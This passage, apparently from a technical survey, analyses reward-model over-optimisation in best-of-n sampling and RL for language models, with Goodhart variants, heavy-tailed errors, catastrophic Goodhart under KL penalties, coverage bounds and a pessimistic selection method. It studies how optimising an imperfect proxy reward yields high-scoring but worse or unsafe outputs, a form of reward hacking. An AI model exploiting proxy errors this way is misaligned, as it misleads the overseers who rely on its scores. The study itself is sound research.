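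Some of the KL divergence in reinforcement learning may have nothing to do with quality, so the higher divergence it reaches before true reward falls does not show that it is safer than best-of-n sampling. If a policy starts every answer with a greeting that the base policy uses once in a thousand answers, and is otherwise unchanged, its KL divergence is $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats. This is about the same as that of best-of-2,700, yet the policy's answers are no better or worse than before. A limit of 10 nats that works for reinforcement learning is therefore little help in choosing a safe n.

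When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the scores at first but reached a higher peak gold score. They also tried the common practice of subtracting a KL penalty from the reward during training. For a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score, so its effect was much like that of stopping training early. They warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

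### What the gold-model method leaves out

The gold model is a learned model and makes errors. In the riddle example, it scored the pothole answer above "A sponge". Gao and colleagues used the same GPT-3 architecture for the proxies and the gold model, and they acknowledge that reward models may be substantially correlated. If a proxy and the gold model both overrate an answer, the experiment records an improvement that a person would not see. Real quality may therefore peak earlier than the gold score.

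The labels were also less noisy than human ones. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, even when the difference was tiny, whereas human labellers often disagree. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, shows how much this can matter. Win rates rose and then fell as optimisation increased when the labels came from people, but showed no fall when they came from a single GPT-4 prompt. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human judges about as often as another human did (65% against 66%), but its labels were much more consistent than people's. The fall reappeared when the simulation used 13 different artificial annotators and flipped a quarter of the labels at random.

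Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the best-of-n experiment with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. With clean labels, they found over-optimisation difficult to observe even at n = 12,500, which took about 700 hours of GPU time for 1,000 prompts. After they flipped 25% of the labels, they reproduced the trends with proxy size and amount of data. Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall with clean labels, so over-optimisation does not require noise, but noise seems to make the fall appear at smaller n. Results with clean labels are probably too optimistic for a reward model trained on human preferences.

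Coste and colleagues also trained five reward models on identical data, varying only the random seed. The one with the highest validation loss did not over-optimise, while others with lower losses did. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. The two results are compatible if validation loss reflects large differences in quality but not the rare errors that separate near-identical models.

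Gao et al., Coste et al. and Aouad et al. each tested their proxies on the same kind of prompts as in training, with responses from the same kind of policy. The three studies therefore isolate selection-induced shift and do not measure how the peak moves when the prompts come from an unfamiliar domain. The fitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ apply only to the combination of reward model, policy and prompts used to fit them.

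### Curves measured with real outcomes

In mathematics, solutions can be checked against an answer key, so no gold model is needed. A year before the scaling law, Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K declined beyond 400 solutions per problem. Their generator and verifier had 6 billion parameters each. One hundred solutions already gave most of the benefit, which fits the flat top of Gao and colleagues' curve. With a pool of 3,200 solutions, a vote among about the top 30 gave the best results. This supports Cobbe and colleagues' explanation for the decline, because a few overrated wrong solutions can rank first but are less likely to win a vote.

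Two years later, some of the same researchers tested well over 400 solutions per problem without reporting a decline. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a process reward model based on GPT-4 and used it to choose among up to 1,860 solutions to each problem from MATH, a harder benchmark. The process reward model's lead over an outcome reward model and majority voting widened as the number of solutions grew.

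The stronger underlying model probably helped, and the training data may have helped too. Lightman and colleagues repeatedly searched for wrong solutions that their current reward model rated highly, had people label the steps, and retrained the model. The training data therefore included many of the errors that best-of-n would otherwise have selected. In smaller experiments, which used the large reward model instead of human labellers, they estimated that focusing on convincing wrong solutions made the data about 2.6 times as efficient. They did not test whether this is what prevented a fall.

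Accuracy can also stay flat. *AgentV-RL* (2026) includes tests of general language models as verifiers. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the verifier, accuracy on GSM8K was 85.5% with 32 candidates, 85.7% with 64 and 83.9% with 128. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the corresponding figures were 81.5%, 80.1% and 81.7%. Quadrupling the number of candidates brought no real gain, but the differences are too small to be evidence of over-optimisation.

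*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (2026) tests the use of imperfect verifiers to select among N candidate robot actions. In one group of tasks involving human safety, the share completed safely fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, while violations of the safety constraints rose from 10% to 18%. In an obstacle-avoidance group, performance dropped between N = 30 and N = 50 and then partly recovered. When the robot had to place a frying pan, the average predicted reward of the selected actions rose from 0.119 at N = 5 to 0.196 at N = 75, while their true reward went from slightly positive to slightly negative. The robot almost never completed that task at any N, so its completion rate showed no early rise. These cases were chosen because they show the problem clearly. With a perfect verifier, more candidates increased safe completion and reduced violations across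 the full set of tasks.

An imperfect scorer does not always make true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant and so ranks every answer correctly.

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) distinguish four ways accuracy can change as the number of samples, n, grows on problems with right and wrong answers: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Going from one sample to two raises accuracy if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. Accuracy at very large n depends on whether correct or wrong answers reach the highest scores. A trial with a handful of samples can therefore show an early gain without revealing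 a later fall.

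## Why errors among the top-scored outputs decide the result

Some reward-model errors only make the improvement smaller than the scores suggest, while others make the returned answers worse as n grows. The outcome depends on how good the highest-scored answers are, because best-of-n sampling returns them most of the time when n is large.

### Regressional and extremal error

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a measure can fail. In a regressional effect, the score is the true quality plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for noise that raised the score. In an extremal effect, selection reaches a range where the usual link between score and quality no longer holds. Causal and adversarial effects require someone to intervene in the system or exploit the measure. Selection alone can produce regressional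 and extremal effects, so these matter most for best-of-n.

Suppose the proxy reward is $S = R + Z$, where $R$ is the true reward, $Z$ is independent noise that averages zero, and both are normally distributed (Gaussian). If $\mu$ is the average true reward, then answers with score $s$ have an average true reward of

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid S = s] = \mu + (s - \mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

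If the noise has the same variance as the true reward, the fraction is one half, and an answer that scores 3 points above average is only 1.5 points better on average. With nine times as much noise variance, it is 0.3 points better. The fraction stays positive however noisy the scores are, so higher-scoring answers are always better on average. Under this kind of error, a larger n may gain very little, but it never lowers the average true reward.

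*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional error as the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' rule supplies the correction. In best-of-n sampling, this correction shrinks every candidate's distance from the average score by the same fraction. That gives a better estimate of the selected answer's quality, but it doesn't change which answer is selected, because the candidates stay in the same order.

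Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways extremal error can arise. The learned relationship may be too simple, like the straight line in the earlier example of answer length. Or the relationship itself may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal error to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes extremal error as harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply.

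Gao and colleagues use the Gaussian formula to interpret their curve, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$. Independent Gaussian noise cannot make true reward fall, but true reward fell in their experiments. They therefore attribute the downward bend $\beta$ mostly to extremal error, and the gap between $\alpha$ and the slope of the proxy reward to regressional error. They did not measure these errors directly, and they acknowledge that noise with a different distribution could also make true reward fall.

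The distinction affects which remedies can work. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, retraining the reward model on fresh labels at regular intervals during reinforcement learning would recover some of the loss they attribute to extremal error but none of the loss from regressional error.

### The calibration curve and the value of one more sample

The calibration curve $Q(u)$ gives the average true reward of answers at score quantile $u$, and best-of-n returns an answer whose quantile has density $n u^{n-1}$. Selection looks only at scores, so a winner at quantile $u$ has the same average true reward as any other answer at that quantile. Averaging over quantiles gives the true reward of best-of-n:

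$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) build their theory on this identity, which they credit to Khalaf and colleagues. Since $Q$ depends only on ranks, squaring a set of positive scores does not change $Q$.

The value of one more sample follows from the same curve. A new draw matters only if it beats the current best. When it does, true reward changes by however much $Q$ rises or falls between the old winner's quantile and the new one's. The new winner jumps over a given level $u$ if all n existing draws lie below it, which has probability $u^n$, and the new draw lies above it, which has probability $1 - u$. Adding up all the rises and falls in $Q$, each weighted by the chance of jumping over it, gives

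$$V(n+1) - V(n) = \int_0^1 u^n (1-u)\, dQ(u).$$

The weight $u^n(1-u)$ is largest at $u = n/(n+1)$. The effect of adding a tenth or eleventh draw therefore depends mostly on how $Q$ changes near the 90th percentile, and the effect of adding a hundredth depends mostly on how it changes near the 99th.

Because the weight is never negative, an additional sample can lower true reward only if $Q$ falls somewhere. If $Q$ rises to a single peak and then falls, each increase in n shifts weight from the rising part to the falling part, so once an extra sample stops helping, no later one helps either, and $V$ has a single peak. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that $V$ has no more turning points than $Q$. It may have fewer, because best-of-n can smooth out a dip in the calibration curve.

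### An example with a bad top 1%

In this invented example, a reward model scores answers that are either correct or incorrect. Of the answers scored below the median, 40% are correct, compared with 70% of those between the median and the 99th percentile. Only 20% of the answers in the top 1% are correct, perhaps because the reward model overrates a certain kind of polished but wrong answer.

The best of n draws falls below the median with probability $0.5^n$ and below the 99th percentile with probability $0.99^n$. Weighting the three accuracy levels by the chance of landing in each range gives

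$$V(n) = 0.4 \cdot 0.5^n + 0.7\,(0.99^n - 0.5^n) + 0.2\,(1 - 0.99^n).$$

| n | Chance that the winner is in the top 1% | Share of returned answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.545 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.615 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.666 |
| 16 | 14.9% | 0.626 |
| 64 | 47.4% | 0.463 |
| 256 | 92.4% | 0.238 |

The fifth sample raises accuracy by 0.0094 by lifting some winners above the median and lowers it by 0.0048 by pushing others into the bad top 1%. For the sixth sample, the gain is 0.0047 and the loss is slightly larger, so accuracy peaks at n = 5. From n = 37, best-of-n is less accurate than a single random answer.

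If 70% of the top-scoring 1% of answers were correct, best-of-256 accuracy would rise from 0.238 to 0.700. The chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one would rise only from 64.1% to 65.2%.

Errors among the top-scored outputs are hard to detect when n is small. If two reward models have calibration curves that differ only in the top share $\delta$ of scores, their best-of-n accuracies can differ by at most $1 - (1-\delta)^n$. With n = 8, that is less than 8 percentage points for the top 1% and less than 0.1 for the top 0.01%. Gui and colleagues conclude that measuring accuracy up to some n cannot rule out a fall at a larger n.

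The curve averaged over prompts can also have several turning points even if each prompt's curve has only one, because easy prompts may have their best answers at a different quantile from hard prompts.

### How large errors shape the top of the curve

Gui and colleagues also work out what happens at the top of $Q$ when the true reward is bounded and the error is independent of it. Their argument compares two explanations for a high score. Suppose a right answer has true reward 1 and a wrong answer 0. A wrong answer with score $s$ must have had an error of $s$, while a right answer needed an error of only $s-1$. If $p$ is the probability density of the error, Bayes' rule gives

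$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid s)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \cdot \frac{p(s-1)}{p(s)}.$$

A high score is therefore good evidence that an answer is right only if the slightly smaller error is much more likely than the larger one. The table applies the formula, assuming that half of all answers are right and every error distribution has a scale of 1.

| Score | Gaussian error | Laplace error | Student's t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
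|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% right | 73% right | 75% right |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

If the reward model's errors are Gaussian, larger errors become rarer at an accelerating rate, so the highest scores belong almost entirely to right answers. True reward keeps improving with n, but very slowly. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, an error becomes rarer by the same factor with each additional point in its size. A score of 100 is then no better evidence that an answer is right than a score of 2, and true reward levels off.

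Student's t distribution is heavy-tailed, so the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential. An error of 99 is almost as likely as one of 100, so a score of 100 gives almost no information about the answer's true reward. At the top of $Q$, average true reward returns to the average for all answers. If any n does better than random choice, true reward must peak at some finite n and eventually fall back towards that average.

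The exact condition is that the error's density is log-concave, meaning its logarithm never bends upwards. Gaussian and Laplace errors satisfy this condition, and with either, no choice of n lowers true reward. For any error distribution that violates it, $Q$ falls somewhere on at least one right-or-wrong task.

If even a tiny share of a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed and the rest are Gaussian, the true quality of the selected output eventually falls back to average as n grows, because the heavy-tailed errors produce almost all the extreme scores. With a smaller share, this only happens at a larger n. A reward model's errors may therefore look Gaussian in every ordinary test, and the model may still fail at a large enough n.

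El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had found the same contrast for a bounded goal. They call a plateau "weak" Goodhart and a harmful decline "strong" Goodhart. For goals without an upper limit, they found that the result depends on whether the goal or the error has the heavier tail. If exceptionally good outcomes are more common than exceptionally large errors, the measure becomes an excellent guide among the highest-scored outputs. This case is less relevant to correctness, which cannot exceed 1, but it could matter where a few answers are far more valuable than the rest.

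### When bad answers have noisier scores

When the reward model's errors are independent of answer quality, best-of-n can fall back to the quality of a randomly chosen answer, but at large n it does not stay below that level. It can stay below that level when the errors vary more for bad answers than for good ones.

Suppose half of all answers are right, and scores are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for right answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for wrong ones. A random right answer outscores a random wrong one 67% of the time. But a score of 5 is four standard deviations above the mean for right answers and only two and a half above it for wrong ones, so only 1.5% of answers with that score are right. The accuracy of best-of-n sampling rises from 50% with one sample to 59% at n = 3, then falls to 40% at n = 16 and 16% at n = 64.

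Gui and colleagues consider Gaussian errors whose spread depends on the true reward. They prove that as n grows, the returned answers converge on the level of true reward with the largest spread, provided that only one level has it. This happens because, at extreme scores, a difference in spread outweighs any difference in average score. If that level is below average, best-of-n eventually does worse than picking an answer at random.

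Selecting on a measure can be harmful even when its error has the same variance at every level of quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error always averages zero and has constant variance, but has a heavier tail for worse outcomes. As selection on the measure becomes stricter, the true goal falls without limit. An audit that checked only the average and variance of the errors would miss the problem.

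El-Mhamdi and Hoang also ran a small simulation of a recommendation system in which the measure underestimates how much users' preferences drift towards what they have already seen. The measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8 across the possible algorithms. Among 100,000 candidates, the one that scored highest on the measure had a true value of 986, while the best had a true value of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard this as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that the top-scored candidate in a large search can be far from the best even when the measure and the goal are highly correlated overall.

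### Simulated reward models

Gui and colleagues tested the theory on simulated scores in 162 combinations of reward distribution, error distribution and correlation between score and true reward. For each combination they drew 20,000 sets of 512 candidates. The main tests used true rewards spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, so a randomly chosen candidate had an average true reward of 0.

| Error | Result up to n = 512, at six correlations from 0.5 to 0.95 |
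|---|---|
| Gaussian | True reward kept rising at all six |
| Laplace | No statistically supported fall at any |
| Student's t with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom | Rise and fall at all six |
| Student's t with 30 degrees of freedom | True reward kept rising at all six |

In Student's t distribution, fewer degrees of freedom mean a heavier tail. With 30 degrees of freedom, true reward must also return to the average eventually, but the return was too slow to appear within 512 samples. So a user who knows only that an error is heavy-tailed cannot tell whether a particular n is dangerous.

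A higher correlation delayed the fall but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the loss between the peak and n = 512 from 0.495 to 0.296. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the peak came at n = 128 and the loss was 0.018.

These peaks cast doubt on a rule of thumb from El-Mhamdi and Hoang. For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest selecting at least a fraction $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$ of the candidates, where $\rho$ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.95, that is about the top third, or roughly best-of-3, whereas the simulated optimum was best-of-32. The two works used differently shaped heavy-tailed errors, so the rule may hold in some cases, but correlation alone does not determine a safe n.

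Another 12 simulations used Gaussian errors whose spread depended on answer quality. In the six where the best answers had the noisiest scores, true reward was always highest at n = 512. In the other six, the worst answers had the noisiest scores, with about seven times the spread of the best, and true reward rose and then fell in four of them. At a correlation of 0.5, it peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 1.939 at n = 512. Since no answer has a true reward above 1.73, best-of-512 was worse than random choice. At a correlation of 0.8, the reward model ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, but true reward fell by 0.600 after peaking at n = 32. At 0.9 and 0.95, true reward did not fall within 512 samples.

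Noise that grew with the reward's absolute value did not have this effect. The best and worst answers were then equally noisy, and the better ones still had the advantage at extreme scores.

The simulations confirm the mathematics and show how large n must be for each effect to appear. They cannot show which errors real reward models make, because Gui and colleagues chose the error distributions. In the real candidate pools they examined, falls were rare and concentrated in code generation.

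### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Developers use the KL penalty in reinforcement learning to keep the policy close to the base policy, where they expect the reward model to be reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, because some policies then have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence from the base policy arbitrarily close to zero.

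The proof takes answers whose scores lie above some high threshold $t$ and makes them more common, though still rare. Suppose the base policy produces a score above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. Raising their frequency to one in a hundred adds at least 10 points to the average score, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. If the threshold is one million, raising the frequency of scores above it to one in 100,000 adds at least as much, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, so that a score above $t$ had probability $e^{-t}$, the same 10-point gain would require about 10 nats at either threshold.

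At a KL divergence this small, the average true reward hardly changes, provided that the true reward is not also heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic Goodhart: the policy has an enormous proxy reward but is no better than the base policy. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post on this work, explains the name by analogy with catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses a skill completely but does not become much worse than random.

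Best-of-n needs a very large n to reach these policies, because it can multiply an answer's frequency by at most n. Raising that frequency from one in a billion to one in a hundred would take an n of at least ten million. Kwa and colleagues also analyse a method closer to best-of-n, which accepts any answer that scores above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of accepted answers returns to that of unfiltered answers as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit.

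In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical calculations with log-normal errors and a bounded goal, the average true value rose, fell and rose again as selection became stricter. They left open whether the second rise would last. It cannot last, because log-normal errors meet the conditions of Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

Kwa and colleagues' theorem about the KL penalty proves that bad policies exist, but it does not show that training would find them. They consider it more likely that both the proxy reward and the KL divergence would grow during training, which might still improve true reward. They also note that the problem cannot occur if the proxy reward is bounded. This protection does not extend to best-of-n, because mapping the scores into a fixed range without changing their order does not change which answer is selected.

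Their experiments found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores looked approximately normal on 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat, but its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to interpret.

Random sampling reveals little about the most extreme scores. A separate search for token sequences that the Starling reward model scored as highly as possible found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but this sequence was extremely improbable under the language model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of reward while diverging from the language model by 13.35 nats of KL divergence. This suggests that Starling's scores are light-tailed, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences. Light-tailed scores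 would also make light-tailed errors likely but not certain.

The most serious objection to the reassuring results for light-tailed errors is that they assume the error is independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate this assumption, which their theorem about the KL penalty does not need. In their example, the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the error is Gaussian for answers with a true reward between −1 and 1 and zero for all others. The error averages zero at every level of true reward and has a light tail, yet selecting ever higher scores does not yield ever better answers. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average true reward as 0. It should be 1, because better answers within the noisy range need a smaller error to reach a high score, but their point holds because the improvement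 still stops.

A lack of independence could also explain why these measurements conflict with the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues observed. If reward-model errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, true reward should not have fallen. Kwa and colleagues think that errors and quality are probably related, so that optimising for large errors also brings out features people dislike. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. They tested neither explanation, but Gui and colleagues' results for unequal noise show that the first could be enough, even with Gaussian errors.

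### What domain shift could change

None of these works measures how an unfamiliar domain changes the distribution of a reward model's errors, so the effects described here are inferred from the theory. Shifting all the scores for a prompt by the same amount would do no harm. More independent Gaussian noise would reduce the gain from selection but would not make true reward fall. If the errors were already heavy-tailed, a lower correlation between score and quality would probably make true reward peak earlier and then fall further, as it did in the simulations.

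Domain shift could also make a rare failure more common. Suppose a reward model gives its highest scores to one kind of bad answer, which makes up one in 10,000 answers in a familiar domain and one in 200 in a new one. At n = 64, best-of-n sampling selects such an answer on 0.6% of prompts in the familiar domain and 27% in the new one. The language switches discussed earlier could be an example, if readers cannot use an answer in the wrong language.

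The effect of unequal noise depends on which answers are unfamiliar to the reward model. If the worst answers in the new domain are the least like the training data, their scores may be the noisiest, and best-of-n with a large n could then do worse than choosing at random. If the best answers are the unfamiliar ones, perhaps because they use specialist notation, the extra noise could help them get the top score. Best-of-n is therefore not necessarily harmful in an unfamiliar domain, and the size of the errors alone does not determine whether it is harmful.

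A histogram of scores from the new domain can mislead in either direction. For example, if every prompt has Gaussian errors but some prompts have much noisier scores than others, the pooled scores may look heavy-tailed. But selection only compares outputs for the same prompt, where the errors are Gaussian and a larger n never hurts.

Whether the top-scored answers are good or bad also cannot be determined from the scores for a single prompt. In the earlier example, half the answers were right, with scores centred on 1, and half were wrong, with more widely spread scores centred on 0. Swapping the labels "right" and "wrong" doesn't change the distribution of scores, but best-of-n then approaches 100% accuracy instead of 0%. Best-of-Tails, which adapts its selection to the tail of the scores, uses no labels and so cannot distinguish the two cases. Telling them apart requires judging the true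 quality of high-scoring answers from the new domain.

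## What average reward-model accuracy can guarantee

Developers usually test a reward model on ordinary outputs, so they learn its average error but little about its error on the highest-scored answers. The average still offers some protection, because best-of-n sampling makes any response at most n times as likely as it was under the base policy and so can raise the average squared error by at most a factor of n.

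### The n-fold bound

Let $\hat r(y)$ be the proxy reward of response $y$ to a given prompt, $r^*(y)$ its true reward, and $\pi$ the base policy. The average squared error over ordinary outputs is

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(\hat r(y) - r^*(y))^2\big].$$

Let $w(y)$ be the factor by which best-of-n changes the probability of $y$. Since $w(y) \le n$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^{(n)}}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[w(y)\,(\hat r - r^*)^2\big] \le n\,\varepsilon^2.$$

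The average absolute error on returned outputs is therefore at most $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$, because an average absolute value never exceeds the square root of the average square.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon^2 = 0.01$. The last column of the table shows a reward model that scores every answer correctly except for one worthless kind, which makes up 1% of draws and always gets the top score.

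| n | Limit on average squared error | Limit on average error | Squared error with a worthless top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.039 |
| 16 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.149 |
| 64 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.474 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.634 |

For small n, the example in which the top 1% of responses are worthless comes very close to the limit, so no better general limit is possible there. At n = 100, the limit covers the whole range of rewards, so it guarantees nothing.

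A reward model that adds 0.1 to every true reward also has $\varepsilon^2 = 0.01$, but it ranks all answers correctly, so it is harmless at any n. The same average error can therefore result in perfect selection or in a worthless answer on 63% of prompts at n = 100.

### Coverage and the loss no method can avoid

Even a good selection method can lose quality if the base policy rarely produces good answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure this loss against a comparator $\pi^*$, a hypothetical policy that produces good answers more often. The loss is the comparator's average true reward minus that of the method in use. The coverage coefficient describes how far the comparator is from the base policy:

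$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\right].$$

If the base policy solves a problem with probability $p$ and the comparator draws only from those correct solutions, each correct solution becomes $1/p$ times as likely as under the base policy, so $C = 1/p$. A success rate of one in five gives $C = 5$ and one in a hundred gives $C = 100$, so a high coefficient means poor coverage.

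Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method, and any $C$ of at least 16 that the base policy allows, there is a case with average squared error of at most $\varepsilon^2$ in which

$$\text{loss} \ge \tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon^2 = 0.01$, the loss is at least 0.25 for every $n$, so drawing more samples can't bring it below that.

A small example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose the base policy has 100 equally likely answers, one with a true reward of 1 and the rest with 0, and the reward model scores them all 0. Its average squared error is only 0.01 because it is wrong about a single answer, but its scores don't help identify that answer. Any selection method gives at least one of the 100 answers no more than a 1% chance of being chosen, and if that is the good one, the loss is at least 0.99. The general bound is weaker because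 it has to cover every base policy, but Huang and colleagues also start their proof from a reward model that gives every response the same score.

### What best-of-n guarantees

For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the loss. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, and with rewards between 0 and 1, it has the form

$$\text{loss} \lesssim \frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

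The term $C/n$ reflects the risk that the sample contains no answer as good as the comparator's. It shrinks as n grows, while $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$, which comes from the n-fold bound, increases. The table uses $C = 10$ and a very accurate reward model with $\varepsilon^2 = 0.00001$. Constants are missing, so only the shape of the trend with n is meaningful.

| n | C/n | √(nε²) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
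| 20 | 0.500 | 0.014 | 0.514 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.032 | 0.132 |
| 342 | 0.029 | 0.058 | 0.088 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.316 | 0.317 |

The best n is of order $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, which gives a limit of order $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. In this example that limit is about 0.05, while the unavoidable loss is of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which is about 0.01.

Huang and colleagues show that a tighter proof could not remove this gap. For any n, they construct a case with an ordinary answer, a good answer and a bad answer. The base policy produces the bad answer with probability $1/(2n)$, and the reward model gives it the highest score. With n = 100 and $\varepsilon^2 = 0.01$, the bad answer can have a true reward of 0 and a score of 1, because one such error in 200 draws adds only 0.005 to the average squared error. Best-of-100 draws the bad answer at least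 once, and therefore returns it, 39% of the time.

When n is small, the sample is unlikely to contain the rare good answers that the comparator favours, so no selection method can match the comparator. Huang and colleagues combine this argument with the previous one to prove that for every n there is a case in which best-of-n loses an amount of the order of $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, although the unavoidable loss is only of the order of $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, ignoring constant factors, these losses are 0.01 and 0.001.

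The gap closes on tasks with right and wrong answers. If the base policy is correct with probability $p$, a comparator that draws from its correct answers makes each of them more likely by the same factor, $1/p$. The largest factor is therefore no greater than the average, $C$, and Huang and colleagues prove that in this case well-tuned best-of-n matches the unavoidable loss up to constants and a logarithmic factor. The required n is of the order of $(1/p)\log(1/\varepsilon)$, or about 12 for a base policy that is right one time in five and a reward model with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

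With graded rewards, a comparator can favour the best answers much more strongly than merely good ones. In a construction from the same paper, the factor by which the comparator favours an answer can average 4.3 but reach 1,024. Best-of-n would need a large n to find the answers with the largest factors, but a large n also makes it more likely to encounter rare reward-model errors.

### How InferenceTimePessimism limits selection

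In best-of-n, n sets both how many answers the method examines and how strongly it favours high scores. Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, which controls the strength of selection with a separate parameter, $\beta$. It aims at the policy $q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\hat r(y)] - \beta\,D_{\chi^2}(q\,\|\,\pi), \qquad D_{\chi^2}(q\,\|\,\pi) = \tfrac12\,(C_q - 1).$$

Here $D_{\chi^2}$ is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance from the base policy, and $C_q$ is the coverage coefficient with $q$ in place of the comparator. The average error under $q$ is at most $\sqrt{C_q\varepsilon^2}$, so the penalty directly discourages the large values of $C_q$ that allow large errors. Pessimism means trusting high scores less on outputs that the base policy rarely produces.

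The best policy multiplies each response's probability by a weight that rises in a straight line with its score:

$$q(y) = \pi(y)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\}.$$

The normalising constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Responses that score below it get no weight at all. Since nobody can list every possible response, the algorithm approximates this policy from samples:

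1. Draw n responses from the base policy and score them.
2. Find the $\lambda$ that makes the average weight in the sample equal to 1.
3. Draw responses again and accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, $(R_{\max} - \lambda)/\beta$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward.
4. Return the first accepted response, or a fresh random draw if the algorithm accepts none of the n.

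Suppose the base policy has four equally likely answers, with scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda$ is 0.7, and the target policy returns the answers with these probabilities:

| Method | Score 0.2 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.8 | Score 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| InferenceTimePessimism, β = 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| InferenceTimePessimism, β = 0.5 | 3.75% | 18.75% | 33.75% | 43.75% |

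Additional samples eventually stop doing harm because the weights are bounded. With rewards between 0 and 1, no weight can exceed $1/\beta + 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the target policy makes no response more than 11 times as likely as under the base policy, however many samples the algorithm draws. More samples only bring the output closer to this fixed target, whereas in best-of-n the corresponding limit is n, which grows with the number of samples.

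Once n is large enough, roughly $1/\beta$ up to a logarithmic factor, Huang and colleagues guarantee, again leaving out constants, that

$$\text{loss} \lesssim \sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

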